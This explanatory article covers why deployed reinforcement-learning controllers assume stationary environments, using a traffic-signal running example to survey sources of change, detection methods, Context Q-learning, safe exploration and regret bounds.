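# Why deployed reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, and why methods for changing environments have advanced slowly

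## Stationary environments and the ways real ones change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher scores. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to traffic signals, stock control, cloud computing, recommendation systems and robots. The standard algorithms assume a stationary environment, in which an action in a given situation has the same chances of leading to each outcome next year as it has today. Roads, machines and markets are mostly not stationary, but designers usually train a controller as if they were and switch its learning off when it goes into service.

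### A traffic signal as a decision process

Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, simulate a road junction that serves as a running example here. Four lanes, each 150 metres long, meet at one signal. The controller bases each decision on the state, which consists of the queue length in each lane, rounded to low, medium or high, and the phase, meaning which lane is due for a green light. With three queue levels in each of four lanes, and four phases, there are 3⁴ × 4 = 324 states. The action is the duration of the green light, from 20 to 70 seconds in steps of five. The reward after each action is the negative of the total queue length.

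A policy is the rule by which the controller chooses, which at this junction means a green time for each of the 324 states. Its value function gives the total reward that the controller can expect from a starting state $s$ if it follows the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\text{expected value of }\;r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\gamma^{3}r_3+\dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes a queue now count for more than an equally long queue later. The best policy is the one with the highest value from every state.

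Together these pieces form a Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, R)$ for the states, actions, dynamics and reward function. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. The notation reflects the assumption of a stationary environment, since $P$ and $R$ depend only on the state and action, not on the time $t$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists this as one of two assumptions behind the proofs that learning converges on the best values; the other is that rewards are bounded. When both hold, there is an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state and never changes, so it can make sense to stop training a controller once it has found a good policy.

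A stationary environment can still be random: cars arrive unpredictably and queues rise and fall, and $P$ accounts for this variation. The environment stops being stationary when the probabilities in $P$ change. Suppose that 40 seconds of green turns a high queue into a low one seven times in ten at noon, but only three times in ten at half past eight, because more cars join the back while the front drains. $P$ then differs between the two times, even though the state and action are the same.

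To allow for this, Padakandla's survey replaces the single MDP with a sequence of them. All share the same states and actions, but each has its own dynamics $P_k$ and rewards $R_k$. One such setting is a context, and the moments $T_1 < T_2 < \dots$ at which one context gives way to the next are changepoints:

$$P(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a)=\begin{cases}P_{k_0}(s'\mid s,a), & t<T_1\\ P_{k_1}(s'\mid s,a), & T_1\le t<T_2\\ \;\;\vdots\end{cases}$$

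The rewards follow the same pattern. If $T_1$ is infinite, the environment never changes and the problem is an ordinary MDP. If a changepoint falls at every step, the rules can change between any two successive decisions. Between these extremes, the best policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions rather than only the current state, and the set of such history-dependent policies is far too large to search.

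Real junctions lie somewhere in the middle. Padakandla and colleagues assume that the inflow of vehicles stays steady for at least three to four hours at a time, and consider that long enough to gather the samples a learner needs. But if a green light lasts 45 seconds on average, the learner makes only 240 decisions in three hours, while the junction has 3,564 state-action pairs. Many of those pairs will rarely arise, but the learner would still have to carry over what it learned on earlier mornings.

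Most of the literature considers only changes in $P$ and $R$, but some definitions are wider. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), for example, also includes changes over time in the available actions and the sensors' readings.

### Where the change comes from

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed controllers should keep learning, and they name four sources of change after deployment.

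A controller's own behaviour can change its environment. For example, a recommendation system can alter its users' tastes by what it keeps suggesting. In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020) point out that a traffic signal that learns to clear its own queue may send heavier traffic to neighbouring signals. Actions can change the state in any MDP, so such effects count as non-stationarity only when the action alters something the state leaves out. Many methods ignore this possibility. The earlier work that *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) reviews concentrates on passive change, in which past actions don't affect how the environment changes.

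The dynamics can also change for reasons the controller can't influence, such as the seasons, a shifting market or ageing hardware. Behdin and colleagues use the example of a pendulum whose joint rusts, so that the same push moves it less as friction builds up.

Goals change too, which alters the reward function $R$ but may leave the transition probabilities $P$ the same. For example, if a city decided to count a waiting bus as forty waiting cars, its traffic signals would have a new task even though the decision itself changed no one's journey.

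The last source is a situation that never occurred in training, such as a collision that blocks two lanes at once. Behdin and colleagues include "black swan" events, which are rare, have severe consequences, and may in effect be treated by a controller as impossible. Unlike with the other three sources, $P$ and $R$ need not have changed at all. The collision may always have had the same small probability but not appeared in the training data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that classify streams of data, between changes that alter the right answer for familiar inputs and changes that only bring unfamiliar inputs. A policy can fail in either case. Broader training can fill a gap in experience, but if the rules have changed, more practice under the old ones does not help the policy learn the new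 ones.

The size of a change matters as much as its cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a single intersection, a learned controller cut average delay by 11–32% across movements compared with an optimised conventional controller, which adjusts its green lights to the cars it detects. After training on one pattern of origins and destinations, the learned controller coped with similar patterns but performed worse under substantially different ones. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (Taschin and Tonguz, 2025) measures the difference between demand patterns and tests the measure on 20 simulated scenarios. Larger differences were associated with longer travel times and lower throughput for both a learned and a conventional controller, but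 the measure explained the learned controller's losses better.

Changes also differ in their timing. A crash that closes a lane is an abrupt change, which the changepoint formula describes directly. Wear in a motor is drift, with no moment at which one context ends, so theorists commonly limit its speed instead. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a class of environments in which no component can change by more than a constant $C$ times the time elapsed. Periodic change brings old contexts back. A taxi service meets the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush every working day, so what it learned yesterday morning is worth keeping. Some restriction on how the environment changes is unavoidable because, as Khetarpal and colleagues note, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from.

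Whether an environment seems stationary can depend on how long it is observed. An industrial robot arm repeating one task seems to work under fixed conditions, but wear in its joints slowly reduces its accuracy, and the change becomes obvious over a long deployment.

### What the state leaves out

Whether an environment counts as stationary depends partly on how the designer defines the state. In the rush-hour example, the dynamics can be written as depending on the hour $h$, as $P(s' \mid s,a,h)$. If the designer adds the hour to the state, so that $\hat{s}=(s,h)$, half past eight and noon become different states. The dynamics are then $P(\hat{s}' \mid \hat{s},a)$, with no separate dependence on time, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again. Designers often do this, but it enlarges the state space. Including 24 hours increases the junction's 324 states to 7,776.

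Khetarpal and colleagues give the general result that adding time to the state makes any MDP with changing dynamics or rewards formally stationary, but this does not always help a learner. When the state includes the time of day, the controller can try a different green time at 8:30 tomorrow and compare the results. But if the state includes the full date and time, each state occurs at most once, so the controller never gets a second attempt to learn from.

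Often no sensor measures a variable that affects the best action. When a football match ends, or a crash two streets away diverts traffic, the best green time at a junction can change while its detectors give the same readings as before. The problem is then partially observable, meaning that the controller cannot tell from its readings which state it is in. The same situation can therefore be described as either non-stationary or partially observable. *Forager* (2026), a test environment for learning agents, treats rewards that switch over time as a form of partial observability because whatever drives the switching is hidden from the agent.

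The hidden-mode MDP is a compromise between the two descriptions. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes it as an environment with a small number of stationary modes, only one of which is active at a time. The controller cannot observe which mode is active and has to estimate it from past observations.

Alegre and colleagues tested how much the choice of state matters. They simulated a grid of 16 junctions, each with its own learning traffic signal, and switched between two contexts every 20,000 time steps. Both contexts had the same number of vehicles. In one, traffic was equal in the two directions; in the other, the west–east routes carried three times as much as the north–south ones. Some signals received only queue lengths, while others also received the density of vehicles on the approach roads.

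Before any change, both kinds of signal had cut total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 under a fixed timetable. Both performed worse after the first switch to unequal traffic. Signals with density readings recovered quickly, and their performance did not drop when unequal traffic returned at step 60,000. The queue-only signals had to relearn because adapting to equal traffic had overwritten what they had learned about unequal traffic. When Alegre and colleagues rounded queue lengths to four levels instead of ten, waiting times after a change rose as much as threefold.

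They conclude that better sensors may improve performance more than cleverer algorithms. The experiment supports this for two contexts in a small simulated grid, where density readings happened to be enough to distinguish them. Density detectors for large roads are expensive, and readings at the junction may not reveal every cause of change.

### Two other uses of the word

Some problems call for a policy that varies with time even though the environment's rules do not. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. A controller starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. A controller that cannot observe the time left cannot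 follow this plan, so its best option is to stay in A. Here, too, the solution is to include the time in the state. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats such finite-horizon problems as ordinary MDPs in which each state includes its step number. The controller can easily be given this number, which restarts with every episode, so these problems avoid the difficulty of hidden change.

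The other use concerns a learner's training data, which shift even when $P$ and $R$ stay fixed. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) list three reasons: an improving policy reaches new states; the true value of each state depends on the policy, so it changes too; and most algorithms train their value estimates partly on other value estimates, which are themselves still changing. These shifts can do lasting damage. In a controlled test on image classification, Igl and colleagues altered the training data for the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes, and the network ended with clearly lower accuracy on new images even after 1,500 passes on clean data. Unlike a change in road layout, though, these shifts are caused by the learner itself and die away as its policy settles.

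### Measuring what change costs

In a stationary environment, a natural measure of a learner is its regret: the reward it lost compared with the best single policy. That yardstick fails once the best policy changes. Dynamic regret compares the learner with whichever policy is best at each moment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) defines it over $N$ episodes, in a form equivalent to

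$$\text{Dynamic regret}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[J_n(\pi_n^{*})-J_n(\pi_n)\right]$$

where $J_n(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under the conditions of episode $n$, $\pi_n$ is the policy the learner used, and $\pi_n^{*}$ is the best policy for that episode.

Suppose a traffic signal plan tuned to the morning earns 10 points in the morning and 4 in the evening, an evening plan does the reverse, and a compromise plan earns 8 in each period. The compromise earns 16 points a day and the other plans earn 14 each, so a controller that always uses the compromise has no regret by the older measure, which compares it with the best single plan. Its dynamic regret is 4 points a day, because switching between the morning and evening plans would earn 20.

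How small dynamic regret can be depends on how much the environment changes. Theorists therefore assume a variation budget, a cap on the total difference between each moment's MDP and the next. Bounds on the best achievable dynamic regret depend on this budget, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, which measures the differences by the distance between successive reward functions and dynamics. Dynamic regret is harder to use in practice than in theory, because calculating it requires knowing the best policy for every moment. Padakandla observes that, under one definition of dynamic regret, it can only be estimated if the context is hidden.

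## What surveys and application studies report

In the 2020 survey, Padakandla concluded that most researchers who apply reinforcement learning to practical problems assume that the dynamics and rewards stay fixed. Padakandla looked at traffic, networked machinery, pricing and marketing, recommender systems and robotics, and found only a limited number of application-specific methods that dropped this assumption. The survey gives no count of studies on either side, so "most" is a specialist's judgement based on wide reading.

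### The proposed explanation

Padakandla attributes the pattern to the order in which a young field tackles problems. Stationary problems are "the first simple step towards more general RL controllers", and researchers were still struggling to make that step work at scale. Deep neural networks and faster hardware had only recently made large problems manageable. Padakandla hoped these advances would also open up applications where a controller that cannot adapt is inefficient.

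The survey also names three obstacles to handling changing environments. First, the controller has to learn quickly after a change, but it can learn only from the samples it happens to collect, which may contain little information about what changed. Second, checking for changes adds computation to algorithms whose computation already grows steeply with the number of states and actions. Third, it is hard to prove that learning converges without assuming a stationary environment, so designers can guarantee little about how the controller will perform.

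Padakandla's survey introduces changing environments as an important challenge for real applications, citing *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019). Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues refer to a review by Khetarpal and colleagues in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), and write that researchers had studied non-stationarity under many different assumptions without finding a general solution. An engineer who wanted to stop assuming a stationary environment therefore had no standard method to use.

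All of this reflects what researchers believe about their field. Padakandla's survey does not test its explanation, for instance by asking designers why they assumed a stationary environment. But other evidence can help test it. If scale was the obstacle, work on changing environments should have come after work on stationary ones and spread as scaling improved.

The first of these fits only partly. Da Silva and colleagues published a method for detecting changes of context, and tested it on traffic signals, in 2006, ten years before deep learning appeared in studies of signal networks. Some researchers, then, did not wait for deep learning. Their system was small, though, which is consistent with Padakandla's account. It covered a 3 × 3 grid of junctions, recorded the occupancy of each road as one of three levels, and chose among three ready-made signal plans.

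### Counts from traffic research

*Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control*, by Noaeen, Naik and colleagues, reviewed 160 papers, published between 1994 and March 2020, that applied reinforcement learning to traffic signals in networks of two or more intersections. The field was growing fast, with 22 of the papers dating from the first 15 years and 27 from 2019 alone. The number of papers using deep learning rose from two in 2016 to 18 in 2019.

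Few of these projects involved anyone who runs traffic signals. Academics worked with industry in 11 cases and with a government in one, in 2018. These counts do not measure how many controllers were used on real streets, because a collaboration may not include a field trial and a trial may not lead to a jointly written paper. They suggest that most of the research was done with little involvement from the cities that would have to approve the controllers.

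The review also gives indirect evidence on whether the controllers kept learning. Sixty per cent of the papers used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state and revises the estimate after every step. Two settings determine how much such a controller adapts. The learning rate is how far each new result moves an estimate, and the exploration rate is how often the controller tries an action at random. Of the 160 papers, 121 did not report the exploration rate and 86 did not report the learning rate, so a reader often cannot tell whether a controller was still learning during performance tests. In Noaeen and colleagues' diagram of the general process, a controller receives states and rewards during training. During testing it receives only states, so it has nothing to learn from.

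Alegre and colleagues compared eight earlier studies of learned traffic signals that touched on non-stationarity. Six varied the flow of vehicles, one kept it fixed and one did not mention it. By their descriptions, only three of the six changed the balance between different streams of traffic, as a rush hour does; the other three made all traffic heavier or lighter. Alegre and colleagues chose these studies for their relevance, so such changes are probably less common in the literature as a whole.

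Papers from 2026 suggest that less has changed than Padakandla hoped. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) notes that few studies test how well a learned policy transfers between times of day, between weekdays and weekends, or to a systematic shift in demand. Using hourly traffic volumes from Kuwait, it compares a learned controller with fixed-time signals and with signals that respond to detected vehicles, then tests moderate changes in demand and separate weekday and weekend patterns. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) examines demand outside the training set and is, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic attempt to understand this kind of robustness. It uses the capacity region, which is roughly the range of demand that a controller can serve without its queues growing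 indefinitely.

Authors make such remarks to justify their own papers, so the remarks are weaker evidence than a count would be. Still, two groups described much the same gap within a few months of each other, six years after the survey, in a field that had adopted deep learning quickly. If scale had been the only obstacle, the gap should have narrowed by now. Both groups also ask how well a trained policy tolerates unfamiliar traffic, which is a different question from whether the policy could learn to handle it.

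Another weakness is the choice of baseline. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* reports that researchers often compare learned signal controllers mainly with fixed-time plans, although adaptive control is the prevailing practice on real roads. A learned controller that outperforms a fixed-time plan under changing traffic may still be no better than the system a city already uses.

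### What happens when learning stops

The assumption of a stationary environment matters only if a change does real harm to a controller that has stopped learning. Alegre and colleagues tested for such harm on the simulated grid described earlier, when traffic first switched from equal to unequal.

They first tested a conventional timetable that gave each direction 35 seconds of green. As expected, it performed worse when traffic became unequal. They then let the signals learn for 20,000 time steps under equal traffic, with exploration falling from 100% of actions to under 5% by the halfway point. When traffic switched to the unequal pattern, they set the learning and exploration rates to zero. Total waiting time rose rapidly and then kept oscillating. It didn't grow without limit because some of what the signals had learned, such as changing the light when one direction is congested, is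 sensible under either pattern.

The signals with density sensors that recovered quickly from the same switch had kept learning, taking a random action 5% of the time. So in this simulation, continued learning restored performance after the switch, which a frozen policy could not do.

The comparison is a little unfair to fixed policies. The frozen signals had not been trained on unequal traffic, but a designer who expects a rush hour can include one in training. Alegre and colleagues argue, in effect, that nobody can prepare for everything, because a set of fixed plans needs one plan for each context and advance knowledge of when to switch, and accidents happen without warning. Their experiment supports this for contexts missing from training, but it does not show how a fixed policy trained on both traffic patterns would have performed.

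Sixteen signals were learning at once, so each was part of a changing environment for the others, but this seemed to be only a minor obstacle. Ordinary tabular Q-learning worked well apart from the losses after each change. Alegre and colleagues expect deep networks to suffer similar losses because standard versions do not represent the sources of change either, but they did not test any.

### Detecting a change with a running total

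Ordinary Q-learning adapts to change without detecting it. Some methods designed for changing environments add a detector, and several of these detectors use a cumulative sum. They keep a running total of the evidence that a new context has begun and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Padakandla's survey gives a version of this rule that Hadoux, Beynier and Weng used in 2014. The original weighs each stored context against a baseline in which every next state is equally likely, and it includes the rewards. A simpler form, with no rewards and only two known contexts, noon and rush hour, is

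$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P_{\text{rush}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{noon}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right)$$

Take the earlier example in which 40 seconds of green clears a high queue seven times in ten at noon but three times in ten in the rush hour. Each time the queue fails to clear, the total rises by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Each time it clears, the total falls by the same amount, but never below zero. Set the alarm at 3, and let the rush hour begin after the fourth observation:

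| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue clears? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 2.54 | 3.39 |

The alarm sounds at the tenth observation, the sixth of the rush hour. The one failure at noon had no lasting effect because the next success cancelled it. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet afternoon would build up a large negative total, and the alarm could not sound until rush-hour failures had offset it.

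A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. With these odds and a threshold of 3, the detector needs about eight observations on average to catch a change, and it raises a false alarm about once in every 115 observations at noon. With a threshold of 5, false alarms fall to about one in 690, but the average delay grows to 13 observations.

Each observation here requires a high queue and a 40-second green. If one decision in ten meets that condition and a decision lasts 45 seconds, eight observations take an hour, much of a rush-hour period. Practical detectors shorten the wait by pooling evidence from many states or by measuring the traffic directly.

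Soilse, a traffic signal controller that Salkham and Cahill presented in 2010, uses the second approach. As Padakandla describes it, a separate module counts the vehicles arriving in each lane, smooths the counts with moving averages, applies a cumulative-sum test to them, and passes the controller a measure of how much the traffic pattern has changed. When the change is significant, Soilse adjusts its learning and exploration rates to help the controller learn the new pattern, without needing to identify the new context.

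### A separate table for each context

Changing the learning rate does nothing to preserve what the controller knew before. Q-learning updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. Suppose that the estimate for a 40-second green is −20 at noon, and that in the rush hour the bracket comes to −30. With $\alpha=0.1$ the first update moves the estimate to −21, and ten of them move it to about −26.5. The noon value is disappearing, and the controller will have to learn it again tomorrow.

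The obvious remedy is to store separate knowledge for each context. Da Silva's 2006 method, RLCD, keeps a model of the dynamics and rewards for each context it has encountered. At each step it scores how badly each model fits recent events and treats the best-fitting one as active. If all of them fit badly, it starts a new model. RLCD doesn't require knowing in advance how many contexts there are or what order they come in, but its success depends on the threshold the designer sets for a bad fit. When Padakandla and colleagues tried RLCD on an environment that changed once, it created more than four models for the two contexts.

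Their own method, Context Q-learning, stores a table of action values for each context and leaves detection to a separate statistical test. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose an action, usually the best one in the current table but sometimes another, and record the state, the reward and the next state.
2. Update the current context's table and leave the others alone.
3. Check whether the records since the last changepoint divide into an earlier and a later stretch with different distributions. The test judges this by comparing the real sequence with randomly shuffled versions of it.
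4. If they do, move on to the next context in a list supplied in advance, and resume its old table if it has one.

The occasional non-best action in the first step helps the controller detect changes as well as learn. Suppose that 40 seconds of green works equally well in two contexts, but 60 seconds is better in the second. A controller that always chooses 40 gets the same results before and after the change, so it cannot detect the change from its records. In the cumulative-sum formula, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so the total would stay the same. To detect such a change, the controller must sometimes choose an action it believes is worse, even during periods when nothing has changed.

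The list in the fourth step is a strong requirement. Context Q-learning does not need to be given the times of the changes or the dynamics, but it does need their order. It tracks its position in the list by counting alarms, so a missed change or a false alarm makes the count wrong, and the controller updates the wrong tables from then on.

Padakandla and colleagues compared the method with ordinary Q-learning in four tests:

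| Test | Measure | Context Q-learning | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated MDP, one change in 2,000 steps | Reward | 366 ± 64 | 287 ± 69 |
| Randomly generated MDP, three changes in 4,000 steps | Reward | 946 ± 147 | 867 ± 89 |
| Sensor that harvests its own energy, one change in 4,000 steps | Cost | 499 ± 49 | 676 ± 51 |
| Traffic junction, one change in a million simulated seconds | Cost | 1,100 ± 34 | 1,400 ± 67 |

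The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. In the sensor test, the controller decides how much stored energy to spend on sending data, and the rate at which the sensor gathers energy changes halfway through. The cost depends on how much unsent data remains. The traffic test uses the junction described earlier, with queue length as the cost, and the volume of traffic changes halfway through.

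Context Q-learning came out ahead each time. In theory, separate tables should help most when old contexts return, but the advantage was only 9% in the test with three changes, where they do return, compared with 27% in the test with a single change. The single-change test also included a version that already knew the best policy for each context and only had to detect the switch. It earned 539, and Context Q-learning closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary Q-learning and this benchmark. Most of the loss seems to have come from having to learn in so few steps, which is Padakandla's first obstacle.

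The traffic result is the most relevant to practice but also the hardest to rely on. The paper's medians of 1,000 and 1,300 for the two methods are inconsistent with its means and standard deviations, because a median can never lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, so some of these figures must be wrong. The test was also easier than real traffic would be, because each volume of traffic lasted 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, compared with the paper's own assumption that real traffic stays steady for three or four hours. The method was compared only with ordinary Q-learning, not with signals run on a timetable or conventional adaptive signals.

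The detector itself dated changes accurately. For a change at step 1,000, its average estimate was step 1,001 with one exploration strategy and step 987 with another. An estimate can precede the change because these figures measure how accurately the test dates a change within a record of events, not how long a working controller would wait before it had enough evidence to switch. In small environments with five states and five actions, every alarm was close to a real change, but the detector missed a quarter of the changes. That is a serious error rate for a method that counts alarms to track its place in the sequence of changes.

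### Exploration with safeguards

A deployed system that stores old policies must still learn each new context by trying actions that may turn out badly. Hamadanian and colleagues built a framework for computer systems that stores policies and guards against this risk. A detector identifies the current environment. The first time an environment appears, the controller goes through one phase of exploration and trains a policy for it. When the environment returns, the controller uses the stored policy. Meanwhile, a safety monitor checks for a danger sign chosen by the designer and switches control to a simple default policy until the danger has passed.

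The experiment used a simulated system that passes web requests to ten servers. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should. To reduce delays, the system can send a copy of a late request to a second server and use whichever answer arrives first. Copying too late prolongs the delay, while copying too soon overloads the servers with duplicates. Every half second, the controller chooses one of six waiting times, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or chooses not to copy. The goal is to reduce tail latency, defined here as the time within which 95% of requests finish. The workloads came from a commercial web service's records for one day in February 2018.

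A policy trained beforehand on a different workload had higher tail latency than one trained on the workload in question, by 188% in one workload and 38% in another. Learning on the live system without a safeguard was worse. Once the queues had grown long enough, every job passed the longest waiting time and the system copied it, which made the queues longer. In some runs the queues passed tens of thousands of jobs and the controller never learned to recover. The safeguard turns copying off when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and lets the controller resume when every queue is below three. Without it, latency during exploration could be ten times as high as the worst case with it.

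The experiments also show that adding the missing information to the state is not always enough. Hamadanian and colleagues gave a single neural network the workload's arrival rate and job sizes, so that it could in principle learn a different response to each workload. When each workload lasted about as long as training took to converge, this network did clearly worse than a set of separate policies. The added readings hardly varied while the network was learning one workload, so they did not prevent it from overwriting what it had learned about the others. When workloads switched a thousand times faster, the single network did as well as the separate policies, because its training covered all the workloads together. Traffic that changes a few times a day could easily be slow enough to cause the overwriting.

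A detection error rate of 10% also did not harm the performance of separate policies, which is an advantage over a method that counts its way through a list. But detection was easy here, as the paper acknowledges, because two readings were enough to tell the three workloads apart. The workloads also changed abruptly on a regular cycle, which the paper describes as not particularly realistic. Finally, switching off the copying lets the queues drain, which gives this problem an unusually convenient default policy that a drone or a chemical plant may lack.

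### Why the methods rarely transfer

Most of these methods depend on something their designers knew about one application. Soilse counts cars, which Padakandla points out ties it to traffic, and he makes a similar criticism of most of the other application-specific methods in the survey. The detector of Hamadanian and colleagues uses job sizes and arrival rates, which the designer has to select. A warehouse robot or a heating system would need different measurements. The general framework carries over, but designers have to rebuild the detector for each application, and in many applications nobody knows which measurements would reveal a change.

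Context Q-learning avoids this by using only states and rewards, which every application has, but it requires the order of the contexts to be known. Padakandla and colleagues defend this requirement in their 2019 paper by saying that the pattern of changes is usually known in practice. Padakandla was less optimistic in a survey a year later, which lists the method among those that assume a known pattern and adds that such changes are often difficult to track. Both statements can be true. At a single road junction, the morning and evening rush hours follow a predictable cycle, but a water main can burst at any time.

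Choosing detection thresholds is another difficulty. Banerjee, Liu and How proposed a detector in 2017 that uses two thresholds, one to start looking more actively for a change and one to switch policies. Padakandla and colleagues tuned it on an environment with five states and five actions, where it found 80% of the changes and 71% of its alarms were correct. With the same thresholds in an environment with eight of each, both figures fell to zero. Banerjee, Liu and How gave no rule for choosing the thresholds, so every new environment needs trial and error, and on a working system each error has consequences. Context Q-learning has no such threshold, and in the larger environments it found every change without a false alarm.

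Padakandla names five methods that could move to other fields after more work. One is Context Q-learning, which would need a more compact way to store its values, because keeping a table for every context soon takes up too much memory. Another is a path planner for drones that keeps a separate model of where people gather, to avoid filming crowds. A third estimates how well a marketing policy would perform as customers change. The other two are for robots. One varies how widely a robot arm explores when friction or the position of an object changes, and the other lets a six-legged robot pick from a set of gaits, each trained for one type of terrain.

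## What changing dynamics do to guarantees and learning time

One obstacle Padakandla names is that convergence proofs assume a stationary environment. In Q-learning, the difficulty is choosing how far each new result should move an estimate. Small corrections average out random variation, but they also make the learner slow to follow a real change.

### Why the proof needs a fixed target

Each Q-learning update moves an estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which is noisy because the same action can lead to different rewards and next states. Padakandla classifies reinforcement learning algorithms as stochastic approximation, a family of methods that estimate an unknown quantity through many small corrections based on noisy measurements. In Q-learning, the unknown quantity is the table of true action values. A stationary environment has exactly one such table, and the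 corrections bring the estimates closer to it on average.

For the estimates to settle on that table, the step sizes must shrink at the right speed. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) states the usual condition, which must hold separately for every action in every state:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t=\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2<\infty$$

The first condition ensures that the learner can correct any initial error, however large. It also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. The second ensures that the noise in the corrections eventually dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both, and for a simple average reward they produce a running average. A constant step satisfies the first condition but not the second.

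If the dynamics or rewards change, so does the table that the estimates should approach. The convergence proof could restart after a single change, because the remaining step sizes still sum to infinity, but convergence may then take a very long time. Suppose that a reward averages 1 for 1,000 samples and 0 from then on. After 1,000 more samples, the running average is still 0.5, and it takes 9,001 samples after the change to fall below 0.1. With a constant step size of 0.1, each new sample shrinks the old estimate by a tenth, so the estimate falls below 0.1 after 22 samples.

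The price of the constant step is permanent noise. If single rewards scatter around their average with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate keeps a variance of $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$ however long the learner runs. At $\alpha=0.1$ this makes it as noisy as an average of only 19 samples. The table below takes $\sigma=1$ and, for the middle column, ignores the noise:

| Step size | Samples needed to fall below 0.1 | Typical error just before the change |
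|---|---|---|
| Shrinking (running average) | 9,001 | 0.03 |
| Constant, 0.01 | 230 | 0.07 |
| Constant, 0.1 | 22 | 0.23 |

If two green times differ in value by only 0.1, a typical error of 0.23 will often make the learner rank them wrongly.

Steps that shrink more slowly are a partial compromise. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), which formalizes convergence proofs so that a computer can check them, uses steps of $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1. Its theorem also assumes that the data come from one fixed policy. With $\nu=0.7$, the estimate in the example would need about 320 samples to fall below 0.1 if the change came after a thousand samples, but about 37,000 if it came after a million. A controller with shrinking steps therefore reacts more slowly to a change the longer it has been in service.

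Traffic at the junction described earlier may stay steady for only a few hours. Even if the controller visited all 3,564 state-action pairs equally often, it would need 41 days to collect 22 samples of each and 46 years to collect 9,001 of each.

### The least a learner can expect to lose

Proofs about changing environments usually concern dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with a policy that is best at every moment. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner cannot reliably distinguish two options in $n$ steps when their averages differ by about $1/\sqrt n$. Choosing the worse option every time loses about $n\times 1/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$ in reward, which is roughly the unavoidable regret when nothing changes.

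If the environment consists of $L$ stationary segments over $T$ steps, and each segment is new to the learner, it has to start learning again in each one. Its regret is $\sqrt{T/L}$ for each segment of length $T/L$, or $\sqrt{LT}$ in total.

When the environment drifts, regret also depends on the variation budget $D$, which here is an upper bound on the total drift, found by taking the largest change in any policy's expected reward at each step and summing over steps. A learner that discards its data every $W$ steps incurs regret of about $\sqrt W$ in each period, or $T/\sqrt W$ in total. Its data also go out of date within each period, which adds at most about $WD$. A larger $W$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when $W=(T/D)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then about $D^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

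Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, describe these rates as optimal even for a learner that knows $L$ and $D$ in advance. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, they give the following for a million steps:

| Environment | Total regret | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 stationary segments | 10,000 | 0.01 |
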